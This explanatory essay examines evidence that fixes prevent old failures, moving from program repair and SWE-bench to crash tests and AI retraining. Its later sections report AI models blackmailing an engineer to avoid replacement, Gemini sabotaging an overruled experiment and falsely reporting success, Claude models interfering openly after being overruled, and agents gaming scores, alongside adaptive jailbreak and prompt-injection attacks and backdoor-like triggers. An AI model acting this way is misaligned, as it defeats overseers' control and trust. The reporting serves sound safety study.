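Engineers usually estimate the factor. ReliaSoft describes the process for a team that finds several types of failure in testing and postpones the fixes until the test is over. The engineers assess how effective each fix will be, then use these assessments to adjust the number of failures seen in the test and project the reliability of the repaired system. The projection therefore depends heavily on how optimistic they are. If the faults caused 100 failures a year and the engineers assume a factor of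 0.9, they will project 10 failures a year. If the true factor is 0.7, there will be 30.

Measuring how much a fix reduces failures requires running the repaired system again. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a report on US defence systems, describes retesting to check that the old types of failure have gone or become less of a problem and that no new ones have appeared. A measurement based on few failures is rough. If a fault caused ten failures in the year before a fix, two failures in the following year suggest a reduction of 80% and four suggest 60%, but luck could easily account for that difference.

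An average factor of 0.7 could also mean either that each fix removes 70% of its fault's failures, or that seven fixes in ten remove all of them and the other three remove none. Across a large number of equally troublesome faults, both remove the same total number of failures, but the difference matters a lot to someone asking about a single dangerous fault.

### Patches that pass every test and are still wrong

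Since the 2000s, researchers have built programs that automatically repair other programs. Many of the early ones tried one change after another until the program being repaired passed all its tests. This method also finds wrong changes that pass only because the tests have gaps. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, review an analysis of two such systems in which the wrong patches that passed outnumbered the correct ones by orders of magnitude. In another early experiment, the program under repair helped to run its own tests, so a bad patch could interfere with the results.

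Repair programs did better when people told them more about what the code should do. AutoFix used contracts, which are conditions programmers write into the code to state what must be true before and after each step. *Automated Fixing of Programs with Contracts* (2014) reports that AutoFix found fixes that passed its checks for 86 of 204 faults, but fixes as good as a programmer's for only 51. Without such help, the results could be much worse. Martinez (2018) describes a manual analysis of 84 patches that passed their tests, which found that the repair systems could correctly repair only nine real Java bugs.

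AI models now write patches for much larger programs, and researchers often test these models on SWE-bench. Each task gives a model a description of a real problem in an open-source Python project, and the benchmark then runs some of the project's tests on the patch. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that human developers screened for unfair tests.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, checked 877 patches that three AI tools had produced and that had passed SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the original developers changed when they fixed the problem. When the researchers ran all the developers' tests, 68 patches (7.8%) failed. They then used a language model to write tests to reveal differences in behavior between each AI patch and the human one, and found differences in 260 patches.

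One of these was for a mathematics program that wrongly gave an error about imaginary numbers when a user created an ordinary point in a certain mode. The AI patch removed the error by switching off the check in that mode, but the program then accepted points that did have imaginary coordinates.

A patch that behaves differently may still be correct, because a problem can have several good solutions. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 patches and judged 22 wrong, four correct and 51 uncertain. From this they estimated that about 11% of all the passing patches were wrong, counting none of the uncertain ones as wrong. If all 51 were wrong, the same calculation would give about 31%. More human judges might not resolve the uncertain cases. In a study that Wu and colleagues review, five professional developers judged each of 189 patches from earlier repair systems, and all five agreed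 on only 118.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) had a language model write wrong patches that could pass the existing tests, and then write new tests to catch them. They ran the new tests on 11,041 previously passing patches from 30 leading AI systems and rejected 2,184, or about 20%. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. In one task, 25 patches worked only if a database password was text, and the original tests had never tried a number. Of 100 rejected patches that they inspected, 47 had faulty logic and 35 handled the main case but missed others.

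For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR had four maintainers from three software projects review 296 AI patches without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them, so METR adjusted the AI results for this strictness. After the adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed SWE-bench's tests.

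That half includes working patches that the maintainers rejected only because of their style or quality, as well as patches that failed to solve the problem or broke other code. The models also had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise a patch after feedback.

When a model keeps revising its patch to pass the same tests, more attempts can also produce more faulty patches that pass. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet's patches initially passed a set of AI-written tests on 229 tasks, but 50 of these patches failed other tests that the researchers had withheld. After the model used the visible test results to revise its work, 251 patches passed the visible tests, but 64 of those failed the withheld ones. Revision produced eight more patches that passed both sets of tests and 14 more that passed only the visible set. The results for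 GPT-4o were similar.

A model that looks for bugs can also break working code. *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (2026) tested two small language models by prompting them to fix short programs repeatedly, including some that were already correct. A round of fixing was at least as likely to break a correct program as to repair an incorrect one. If those chances stayed constant, the share of correct programs would eventually settle at half or less, even if every program had been correct at the start. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-7B, and much stronger ones are now available.

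### What flaws in the benchmark do to the numbers

SWE-bench Verified has problems of its own. OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of 138 of its tasks, and they found tests that accepted only one particular implementation or checked for requirements missing from the problem's description. Wu and colleagues point out that the share of bad tasks in this group can't be generalized to all 500, because OpenAI had picked tasks on which models gave inconsistent results. The software that reads the test results also had errors, and when another team corrected it, the verdict changed for 79 patches.

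Overly strict tests reject good patches and make AI systems look worse than they are, while weak tests let bad patches through and inflate their scores. A model may also have seen the original human patch in training, which would make its success on an old bug weak evidence of how it would do on a new one.

Attempts to correct the benchmark have the same weaknesses. Yu and colleagues found that their new tests were too strict in 53 of the 500 tasks. Leaving out those tasks reduced the patches they rejected from 20% of the total to about 15%, or 1,683 patches. The most reliable figure is probably the lowest, the 7.8% of patches that failed tests written by the projects' own developers. Nearly all these patches come from AI systems from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may not hold for newer models.

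### Using these rates to judge an assurance

For an ordinary fix to a large program, it seems reasonable to start with a chance of between one in ten and one in four that the fix is wrong, and then adjust for the circumstances. If the robot failed because its processor was busy uploading video, it had a timing problem, and 39% would be a better starting point. A lower estimate is reasonable for a small change to clear code by someone who knows it well and has no deadline, or for a fix from an organisation that has tracked all its earlier fixes and can show that few of them failed.

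All these rates describe changes to code. A programmer can point to the lines a patch changed, but further training alters a model in ways that nobody can read line by line. Only experiments on trained models can show how often their old failures return. The rates are even less informative about revised procedures, such as NASA's new arrangements for handling engineers' warnings.

Even for code, the rates probably understate how often an assurance fails. These studies count a fix as a success if it removes the bug it targeted without creating another, even if a different fault later causes the same kind of accident, as happened with the Therac-25.

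## Testing the new system on the old failure

Average failure rates give a starting estimate, but they cannot show whether a particular fix worked. The most direct check is for the engineers to recreate the conditions of the old failure and run the old version in them, then the new one. The old version should fail, and the new one should not.

The first run is needed even though everyone knows that the old version failed, because it failed on the street and the test may lack whatever made it fail there. Suppose the delivery robot's real problem was the video upload and not the sun. If the engineers replay the camera recording on a workshop computer that isn't uploading anything, both the patched and the unpatched robot will stop. Testing the unpatched robot would show the engineers that their replay lacks something and that their diagnosis might be wrong. AECL's engineers could not reproduce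 the Hamilton overdose, so they had no test that could show they had fixed the Therac-25.

A test that only approximately re-creates an old failure may not show whether a new system avoids it. In March 2023, a car belonging to Cruise, a driverless taxi company, ran into the back of an articulated bus. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) says that the problem would not recur after a software update. In a separate explanation, Cruise says that the collision depended on the positions of the vehicles, the car's speed, and the bus slowing within a few seconds of its front section disappearing from the car's view. In simulation, such collisions were extremely unlikely even under very similar conditions, so the old software would have passed almost any approximate re-creation of the crash. A test could therefore provide evidence about the update only if it matched the original conditions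 closely enough for the old software to crash.

The two runs should also differ only in the system version. If the engineers run the old software on the robot's own processor and the new software on a faster one, the faster processor might explain the pass.

### Beyond a single replay

Once the old version has failed a test and the new one has passed it, the test is worth keeping as a regression test. Programmers can undo a fix by accident months later, for instance by merging an older copy of the code, and rerunning the test on every release should catch this. Logs of real use are one source of such tests. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) says that the company takes some of its simulated scenarios from logs of its cars' drives on public roads. Test equipment changes too, so engineers should occasionally run the old version again to check that it still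 fails.

A regression test covers one set of conditions. After a Cruise car hit a pedestrian on 2 October 2023 and then dragged her as it pulled over, Cruise (2023) told regulators that with its new update the car "would have remained stationary", a claim about that single event. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, before writing the update the company had spent about three weeks reviewing past driving data and simulating comparable circumstances to find when else the problem could occur. Such a review gives engineers a range of conditions in which to test the fix.

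For the robot, they could vary the height of the sun, the speed of the car, its colour, the moment it appears and the load on the processor. For a language model, they could reword the request, translate it, or put it at the end of a long conversation. Six conditions with five settings each give 15,625 combinations, so it makes sense to concentrate on the region where passes turn into failures. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) automates this kind of search for driverless cars, starting from real crashes.

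The engineers chose which conditions to vary, and they probably chose the ones they had in mind when they wrote the fix. Running more variants doesn't solve this, since a thousand variations on low sun won't reveal a problem with uploading video. Held-out variants are therefore stronger evidence.

Crash tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US organisation, show how much a held-out variant can matter. In 2012 IIHS introduced a test in which a quarter of a car's width, always on the driver's side, hits a barrier at 40 mph. Manufacturers changed the structure of 97 vehicles in response, and nearly three-quarters of these then earned the top rating, "good". In *Small overlap gap* (2016), IIHS ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good ratings. Only one would have earned a good rating on that side, while three would have been rated acceptable,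 two marginal and one poor. The barrier pushed 13 inches farther into the worst car, a Toyota RAV4, than it had on the driver's side.

Inspection would have missed some of the weaknesses that the second test found. The RAV4 and one other car had visibly different structures on the two sides, but two of the cars that looked symmetrical also did substantially worse on the passenger's side. IIHS also ran an older test, which uses 40% of the car's width, on the passenger's side of two of the SUVs, and both did well. Its engineers had expected this because countries that drive on the left run that test on the other side, so manufacturers selling worldwide had a reason to strengthen both sides.

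Even if the new system passes on held-out variants, the fix may not be the reason. A release usually contains many other changes that might have stopped the failure. Engineers can check by building the new version without the fix and running the test again. If the failure returns, the fix was preventing it. If it doesn't, something else in the release is preventing it, and that protection could disappear with the next update. For example, a new route planner might keep the robot away from crossings that face the sun until someone changes the routes. Engineers can't remove a fix from an AI model after further training, so the equivalent test is to train a second model in the same way but without the corrective examples, which can be expensive.

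### Failures that happen only some of the time

Many AI models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can fail on a request once and handle it properly the next time. A single pass is therefore very weak evidence that the new system avoids the old failure.

Suppose a model gave dangerous advice in 2% of trials of a certain request. Its developers train it further, and the new version answers safely 50 times out of 50. If the training had changed nothing, the model would still have a 98% chance of answering safely on each trial, so it would pass this test about 36% of the time (0.98 to the power of 50). To bring that chance below 5%, the developers need 149 trials without a failure. In general, the number of trials needed is about three divided by the old failure rate, so a failure that happened once in 1,000 trials requires about 3,000 safe answers in a row.

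Passing all 149 trials is evidence that the failure rate has fallen, but the fix may have worked only partly. A model whose failure rate had dropped from 2% to 1% would pass all 149 about 22% of the time. Showing that the remaining rate is very low takes many more trials.

The calculation also assumes that the old rate really was 2%. If that figure came from three failures in 150 trials, it is a rough estimate. Suppose the new version then has no failures in 150 trials. Even if the two versions were equally likely to fail, three failures among the 300 trials would all come from the old version about 12% of the time. So the developers need plenty of trials of the old version as well. The trials also need to be independent. Running the model 149 times with the same random settings might produce the same answer 149 times, which would count as only one trial.

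### Rebuilding real crashes

A recording is no longer a good guide once the new version does something different. If the patched robot brakes earlier, the approaching driver might react differently, but the recording shows only what the driver did in the original accident. Developers of driverless cars can avoid this problem by rebuilding the crash in a simulator, where the car under test moves freely.

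In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) tested Waymo's software in simulations of fatal crashes that happened between 2008 and 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo was running a driverless taxi service. They found 107 fatal crashes, all involving human drivers, and could use 72. An outside engineering firm reconstructed how the vehicles had moved from police reports, photographs and other records. The firm did not know who wanted the reconstructions or why, so it had no reason to make them easy for Waymo's software.

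The researchers then replaced one of the human drivers with the software. If that driver had been speeding, a Waymo car that started from the same place and kept to the limit might reach the junction after the other vehicle had gone, and avoid the crash without reacting at all. So the researchers adjusted the Waymo car's starting position until the two vehicles would collide if neither reacted. They also started it far enough back that its sensors could not yet detect the other vehicle, and programmed the other vehicle never to brake or swerve. The adjustment serves the same purpose as making the old version fail first, because it ensures that a car that does not react will crash.

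In 52 simulations, the software replaced the driver whose unexpected move had led to the crash, and it avoided a collision every time. These crashes were relatively easy to avoid, because the original drivers had done things like run red lights and drift out of their lanes. Software that obeys the rules and stays in its lane will avoid most such crashes without any emergency manoeuvre. The other 39 simulations were harder, because the software had to respond to someone else's mistake. It avoided 32 of the crashes, 12 of them by braking or steering hard, and reduced the risk of serious injury in four. In the remaining three, another vehicle ran into the back of the Waymo car, as in the original crash.

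The simulations used only one reconstruction of each crash and average sensor performance, and they left out most of the surrounding traffic. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that some of the successes had small margins, so slightly different conditions could have produced a collision. They ran each case five times and reported the worst outcome, although the five runs either all ended in a crash or all avoided one. That suggests the software was not behaving erratically, but if it had a 2% chance of failing in a particular crash, five runs would miss the failure about 90% of the time.

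The more serious limitation is that these were human failures, and an automated car may fail in ways that people do not, as Scanlon and colleagues say. A human driver is unlikely to stop for a school bus and then drive past it to get out of the bus's way, so human crashes would probably not have warned Waymo about that fault. Waymo also has a larger collection of thousands of scenarios, and it considers adding any collision it observes in its road testing, so the collection can include failures peculiar to its cars.

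Waymo later compared its software with a model of an attentive human driver in the same crashes, which is a more demanding comparison because some of the original drivers may have been distracted or drunk. Other researchers have worked on the quality of the reconstructions. In *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026), two independent assessors found that rebuilt crashes matched the original reports well, especially on roads with a simple structure. In *TRACE*, Salsabil and Elbaum (2026) used US government reports to rebuild 52 crashes on maps of the actual roads, and published them for anyone to use.

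### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI uses a similar method, first described in December 2025, for language models. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take conversations that people had with an earlier version of ChatGPT, remove identifying information, and cut each one off after a message from the user. The unreleased model then writes the next reply. Another model checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the rate of each kind is used as a forecast of its rate after release. After release, the researchers run the same check on real conversations to see how accurate the forecasts were.

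They compared these forecasts with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a collection of real requests that had led earlier models to misbehave and that in effect serve as regression tests. In 13 cases, a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common from one model to the next. The replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and the Challenging Prompts in only seven. For extremist content, every model had a perfect score of zero on the old requests, while the rate in real use rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. A developer who looked only at those requests would have missed the increase, although the collection is mainly meant to stress models rather than estimate rates.

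The replay's forecasts of actual rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). Most of the comparisons were retrospective and covered models already in use. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts before the release, then revised them after it but before seeing the results. Overall, the revised forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2, although they were more accurate for most of the rates that changed substantially.

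The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, OpenAI's name for an old failure in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had carried out a search. GPT-5.2 did this in 11 of every 100,000 replies. The replay predicted that the rate would fall to 1.7 with GPT-5.4, which would have looked like a successful fix. In real use it rose to 35.2, more than three times the GPT-5.2 rate.

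To find out why, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. A realistic replay should have reproduced the rates seen in real use. It often did not, and this mismatch accounted for most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference, since corrected, between the software they used to generate the replies and the software that runs ChatGPT. Developers can run the same check on the old model before releasing a new one. If GPT-5.2 does not show calculator hacking about 11 times in 100,000 when its own conversations are replayed through it, a low rate for its successor is weak evidence of improvement.

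Replay is harder for agents, because their actions have results. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes giving a new model the tool results that the old one received and comparing their conclusions. This is safe and inexpensive, but if the new model opens a different file, the record won't contain the result. Running the agent on live systems would provide it, but could also cause the harm that the test is supposed to prevent. Williams and colleagues instead used another model to generate realistic results, giving it the original record, a copy of the code from that time, and examples of past results. They then asked a model to tell a real session from a simulated one. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these materials, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, which is about what guessing would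 produce.

OpenAI says its replays cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Replaying old conversations may also miss new uses that a new model attracts.

### When developers tune to the test

A test loses value once developers can see its results and try again, even if they are honest. Suppose the original model failed 2% of the time, and they train ten new versions that are no better. Each version has a 36% chance of passing all 50 trials, so the chance that at least one will pass is about 99%. With 149 trials, that chance is still about 40%. If the developers release a version because it passed, they will have chosen it for its luck. They can guard against this by testing the chosen version on trials that played no part in the choice.

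Training can cause the same problem more directly. If developers include the failed request and a good answer in the training data, the model may learn the answer without learning to handle similar requests. This can also happen by accident, as with the human patches for SWE-bench, when a published test ends up in data collected from the internet.

Tuning to a test can still do good. *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (The Truth About Cars, 2017) reports that after IIHS published its passenger-side results, manufacturers improved that side and the next group of cars did much better. Passengers in those cars are presumably safer. But because manufacturers now expected the passenger-side test, it could no longer show whether they were protecting people in crashes that nobody had announced a test for. The same thing happened to the institute's side-impact test. When it began in 2003,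 only about one in five models earned a good rating. Eventually nearly all did, including all 20 small SUVs in IIHS's *Small SUVs struggle in new, tougher side test*, but those SUVs' results varied widely when the institute made the test harder.

One remedy is to make the test unpredictable. IIHS randomly chooses which side of a car's roof to test for strength, as Mays reports for Cars.com, so a manufacturer has to strengthen both. The procedure can be public, because only the choice of side needs to stay secret. This works when the tester can list all the variants that matter. Otherwise, someone outside the development team can keep a private set of variants and tell the developers only whether the system passed. Each result still reveals a little about the set, so it needs replacing if the developers use it often. When a private variant exposes a failure, the developers need the details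 to repair it. That variant can then serve as a regression test, but someone has to write a new one to replace it in the private set.

Recent conversations are useful for replay because new ones keep arriving and developers cannot have tuned a model to a conversation that had not yet happened. But OpenAI draws its sample from users who allow it to use their data to improve its models, so it would have to keep those conversations out of training. Outsiders can use public conversations, which let anyone repeat the test, but a new model may already have trained on them. The forecasts may also be less accurate. When Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's own recent data.

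## Experiments on AI models trained out of a failure

Held-out variants and replayed conversations can show that a retrained AI model has stopped misbehaving in the conditions tested, but not whether the training removed the tendency to misbehave. The training may only have narrowed that tendency, so that the model still misbehaves in untested conditions. The model may also behave well only when it recognises that someone is testing it. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness".

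Researchers can't observe these differences directly in the retrained model, so they have to find them by experiment. Some test a fix by trying to break it. Others deliberately cause a failure, train it away, and look for what remains of it.

### Tests designed to defeat the fix

In an adaptive test, a tester who knows how a fix works uses that knowledge to try to defeat it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) write in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that if the developers change the defence afterwards, the tester has to start again with knowledge of the new version. By that rule, the repairs OpenAI made after its red-teaming in the autumn of 2026 needed another round of testing.

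Researchers have long used adaptive tests on image classifiers, programs that label pictures. Small changes to a picture can make a classifier mislabel it, and researchers have published many defences against this. Other researchers soon broke most of the early defences, whose inventors had tested them only against old and fairly weak attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that hardly any inventors tested their defences adaptively in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020.

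Tramèr and colleagues tested thirteen newer defences from the field's leading conferences, chosen to illustrate different ideas, and got past every one. One defence's classifier was claimed to label 50.0% of pictures correctly under attack, but it labelled only 0.16% correctly in the new test. Another defence was supposed to detect 71.4% of altered pictures and detected none.

The developers of all but one of the defences replied and accepted that the new attacks worked. Many had tested in good faith, but they had often reused an attack built for an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. So a developer's statement that "we tried to break it ourselves" is weaker evidence than it sounds, even when it is true.

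Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, did the same for language models. They tested 12 defences against jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to produce something its makers forbid, and prompt injections, in which someone hides instructions in a document or web page the model reads. The inventors of most of these defences had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences.

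Three of the defences trained a model on examples of past attacks, much as developers retrain a model on records of its own failures. One of these models had let through 2% of the attacks in a standard collection, but adaptive attacks succeeded against it 96% of the time and against another every time. Nasr and colleagues point out that researchers had already seen this problem with image classifiers. Training a classifier against a fixed set of attacks did not protect it from new ones, although generating fresh attacks throughout training gave some real protection against attacks of that type.

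One defence relied on a hidden check, but attacks designed without knowledge of it still succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 95% for attacks designed with that knowledge. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. Together, the participants succeeded in every one of a selected set of cases, while an automated search succeeded in 69% of them.

These percentages measure what a determined attacker with plenty of computing power can do, not how often a model will fail with ordinary users. A filter that an expert can defeat may still stop many careless attempts. An adaptive test sets a harsher standard than real use for failures that nobody is trying to cause, such as a delivery robot missing a car in low sun. It is the right standard when a person or the system itself will search for weaknesses, as OpenAI's agents did when they kept looking for ways out of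 their sandboxes.

A defence that survives testing may still have a weakness that the testers missed. Nasr and colleagues say that surviving a test means only that the test failed to show the defence is broken. The strength of this evidence depends on who tried to break the defence, for how long, and how much they knew about it.

### Training that hides a failure

An adaptive test can show that a fix leaves gaps, but not how training produced them. To study this, researchers have caused a failure on purpose, so that they know exactly where it came from.

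In emergent misalignment, training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. Developers have proposed several ways to prevent or undo this. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them, and each removed most or all of the misbehaviour on the standard questions. The researchers then changed the questions slightly to resemble the bad training data.

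In one experiment, GPT-4o was trained on recipes. Four-fifths were ordinary recipes without fish, and the other fifth were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The trained model gave no harmful answers when asked what to do when bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were harmful when the question was about a fishing trip. It also scored as well as the original model on a test of truthfulness, so there was no general decline that could have revealed the problem.

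In the experiment that most directly imitated a fix, Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code until they were broadly misaligned, then trained them further on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The models then passed the standard tests, but they still misbehaved when the researchers told them to format their answers as Python code, which made the requests resemble the original training on insecure code.

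Mixing good and bad examples from the start had a similar result. When a fifth of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions, but 22.3% of the time when it had to answer in the code format. For the newer GPT-4.1, the rate in the code format was 31.2%.

Training could plausibly have this effect. In the recipe data, poison appeared only with fish, so a model that learned "harmful with fish, harmless otherwise" would fit the examples perfectly, and the ordinary recipes would not correct it. Likewise, training on thousands of polite conversations does little to teach a model what to do when a request looks like a programming task.

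The third method added an instruction to the bad examples to make the behaviour seem acceptable, so that the model would not learn it as a general trait. This also left triggers behind. The misbehaviour could return in response to the added instruction or to harmless instructions of a similar form, including some with the opposite meaning. A developer would be unlikely to think of testing the harmless ones.

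Dubiński and colleagues describe their experiments as small and artificial, but still think the three methods may be worth using because they often reduced misbehaviour even when the trigger was present. Rates were also lower when the models trained on their own answers or on examples that included reasoning. Even so, the experiments suggest that developers who know what training or which situations produced the old failure should put features of those situations into otherwise unrelated requests. Ordinary questions aren't enough, because they would also give a clean result if the training had only narrowed the failure.

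### How Anthropic stopped Claude from blackmailing people

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published an unusually detailed account of training a failure out of models it later released. In 2025 it placed AI models in fictional companies, where they could read and send email. In the best-known scenario, the model learned that an engineer was about to replace it and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the replacement. The programmer Simon Willison reports that Anthropic tested 16 models, and that models from every developer did something similar in at least some cases. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* reports that they often did so despite direct orders not to.

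In one test, Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the same test. That result alone could mean either that Anthropic removed the fault or that it only taught its models to pass this one test.

In the longer technical version of *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first asked whether Anthropic's training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour or had simply failed to cover it. They favour the second explanation. Nearly all of the safety training for Claude 4 had consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools, and it did not carry over to a model acting on its own with an email account. They think the model in that setting fell back on what it had learned from the internet about how AIs behave in dramatic stories. In line with this,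 Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much less in one test when the AI in the scenario was named Claude than when it had another name.

They then trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of a model behaving well in scenarios very like the tests. Across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime), the average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also reasoned about the ethics of the situation, the rate fell to 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this training it fell to about 1%.

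Training on close copies of the tests cut the failure by 95% on those tests, and a company could truthfully have announced that reduction. But the training did not reduce misbehaviour on a separate automated audit, which covered a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without making it much rarer.

Another set of examples, in which a person faced an ethical dilemma and asked the model for advice, worked better. These examples were quite unlike the tests, because the model had no dilemma of its own and no tools to act with. They reduced misbehaviour on the tests as much as the largest set of close copies had, but used about 3 million tokens (fragments of text) of training instead of 85 million. The model also did better on the separate audit. This is good evidence that the training generalised, because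 the model is unlikely to have passed by memorising what a blackmail test looks like.

The quality of the training examples mattered a great deal. In the last step of preparing them, a Claude model rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles for Claude more closely. Without this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, almost as high as with no training. So a general description of a fix, such as "we trained it on ethical dilemmas", is weak evidence that the fix worked.

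The released models show the same contrast. Of these, Anthropic trained only Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on close copies of the tests. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, and its blackmail score was close to those of Opus 4.5 and later models. But it misbehaved much more often than they did in situations far from its training.

There is some evidence that the improvement lasts, because models that started with better safety training kept their lead through a later stage of reinforcement learning. However, that stage focused on harmlessness, so it was the kind of training most likely to preserve the improvement. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would withstand training that rewards cheating, and they say that Anthropic's audits can't rule out situations in which Claude would choose to do something catastrophic.

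A perfect score on the blackmail test is also weaker evidence for later models than it was for the models in the experiments. Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 had finished their initial training before Anthropic published the blackmail research, so that training could not have included accounts of it. Later models may have been trained on such accounts, since the scenario attracted a lot of press attention.

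### The sequel in other scenarios

If Anthropic taught its newer models something general, they should also behave well in scenarios that don't involve blackmail. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures in models from several companies. They used Petri, a tool in which one AI model acts out a situation for another and a judge model grades what happened.

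In one scenario, a model worked as a research assistant at a fictional AI laboratory. It had objected to an experiment on ethical grounds, and the project's leader had overruled it. The researchers ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models to see whether the model would interfere with the experiment anyway. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered 19 times and hid what it had done in 11 of those runs. In one case it replaced a crucial file with zeros and then reported that the experiment had run successfully.

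None of the five Claude models hid any interference in 100 runs in total. But in 39 of those runs, the model blocked or altered the experiment without permission and then told the team. The rate ranged from 2 runs in 20 for Opus 4.7 to 13 in 20 for Opus 4.6.

As with the loss of Columbia, whether this counts as a recurrence depends on how we describe the original failure. If the failure was threatening or deceiving people, these runs contain no sign of it. But if it was acting against the people in charge when the model disagreed with them, the newer models still do that fairly often, though openly. An employer would much prefer open interference because someone can reverse it, but a company would be wrong to say that its models no longer act against their operators.

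A model that showed no hidden interference in 20 runs could still have a true rate of up to about 16%. Lynch and colleagues repeatedly adjusted the scenario to produce failures in certain models, especially Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a low rate for another model may only mean that nobody had adjusted the scenario for it. This makes the result for Opus 4.5 more impressive than the results for the other Claude models. The 12 models also did not include Opus 4, which had blackmailed so readily. Without a run in which the old model fails, nobody can say how much of the good behaviour came from the new training.

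### Letting AI systems look for the fix

Anthropic's researchers found their better training examples by trying many versions, which takes time. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents do the searching. For each of ten failures, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours reading the research literature, proposing training methods, trying them on a small model and sharing their results.

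The ten failures were agreeing with a user's mistaken belief, obeying jailbreaks, obeying injected instructions, seeking power, lying under pressure, making claims that a source didn't support, showing social bias, revealing private information, gaming a measure of success, and hiding uncertainty. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, so any improvement had to come from the method.

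Chen and colleagues scored a method by how much of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. If the untrained model scored 60% on a test and the trained one 80%, the method had closed half the gap. Each failure had three to five tests, and they combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes a root. A method that greatly improved two tests but left a third unchanged would score zero. This discourages agents from fixing only one form of a failure.

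The approach seems to have worked, since the top-scoring method beat the untrained model for all ten failures on a further test that the agents never saw. The improvements also held on models up to 4.7 times the size, and in Petri audits for almost every failure and length of conversation. When the agents had only one test to improve on, the results did not generalise, which fits what Kutasov and colleagues found with close copies of the blackmail test.

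The Petri results are the most independent of these because the researchers did not use Petri to choose anything in this part of the study. They did use the unseen test to choose which of the leading methods to audit, so that test was no longer fully independent for the chosen method.

To check for side effects, Chen and colleagues tested each trained model on general knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. They rejected a method only if the trained model's range of likely scores fell entirely below the untrained model's. A method could therefore pass despite causing a real but modest loss in these abilities, or any amount of damage to abilities they did not measure, such as programming.

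Twenty-eight human researchers also submitted a total of 30 proposals, covering seven of the ten failures. All had worked on AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the ten. They spent up to eight hours on each proposal. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it.

The contest favored the agents. The human researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results and could not revise them, whereas the agents' best method came from about 150 attempts. The highest of 150 noisy scores is also usually partly due to luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and do not treat the result as a direct comparison. A fairer reading is that agents can test many ideas cheaply, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for a human researcher, and that people can then refine the best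 ones.

Chen and colleagues confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In others, agents wrote training examples that imitated a test, or disguised a forbidden step to get it past the reviewing model. As far as the researchers could tell from their monitoring, none of the methods they report came from these attempts.

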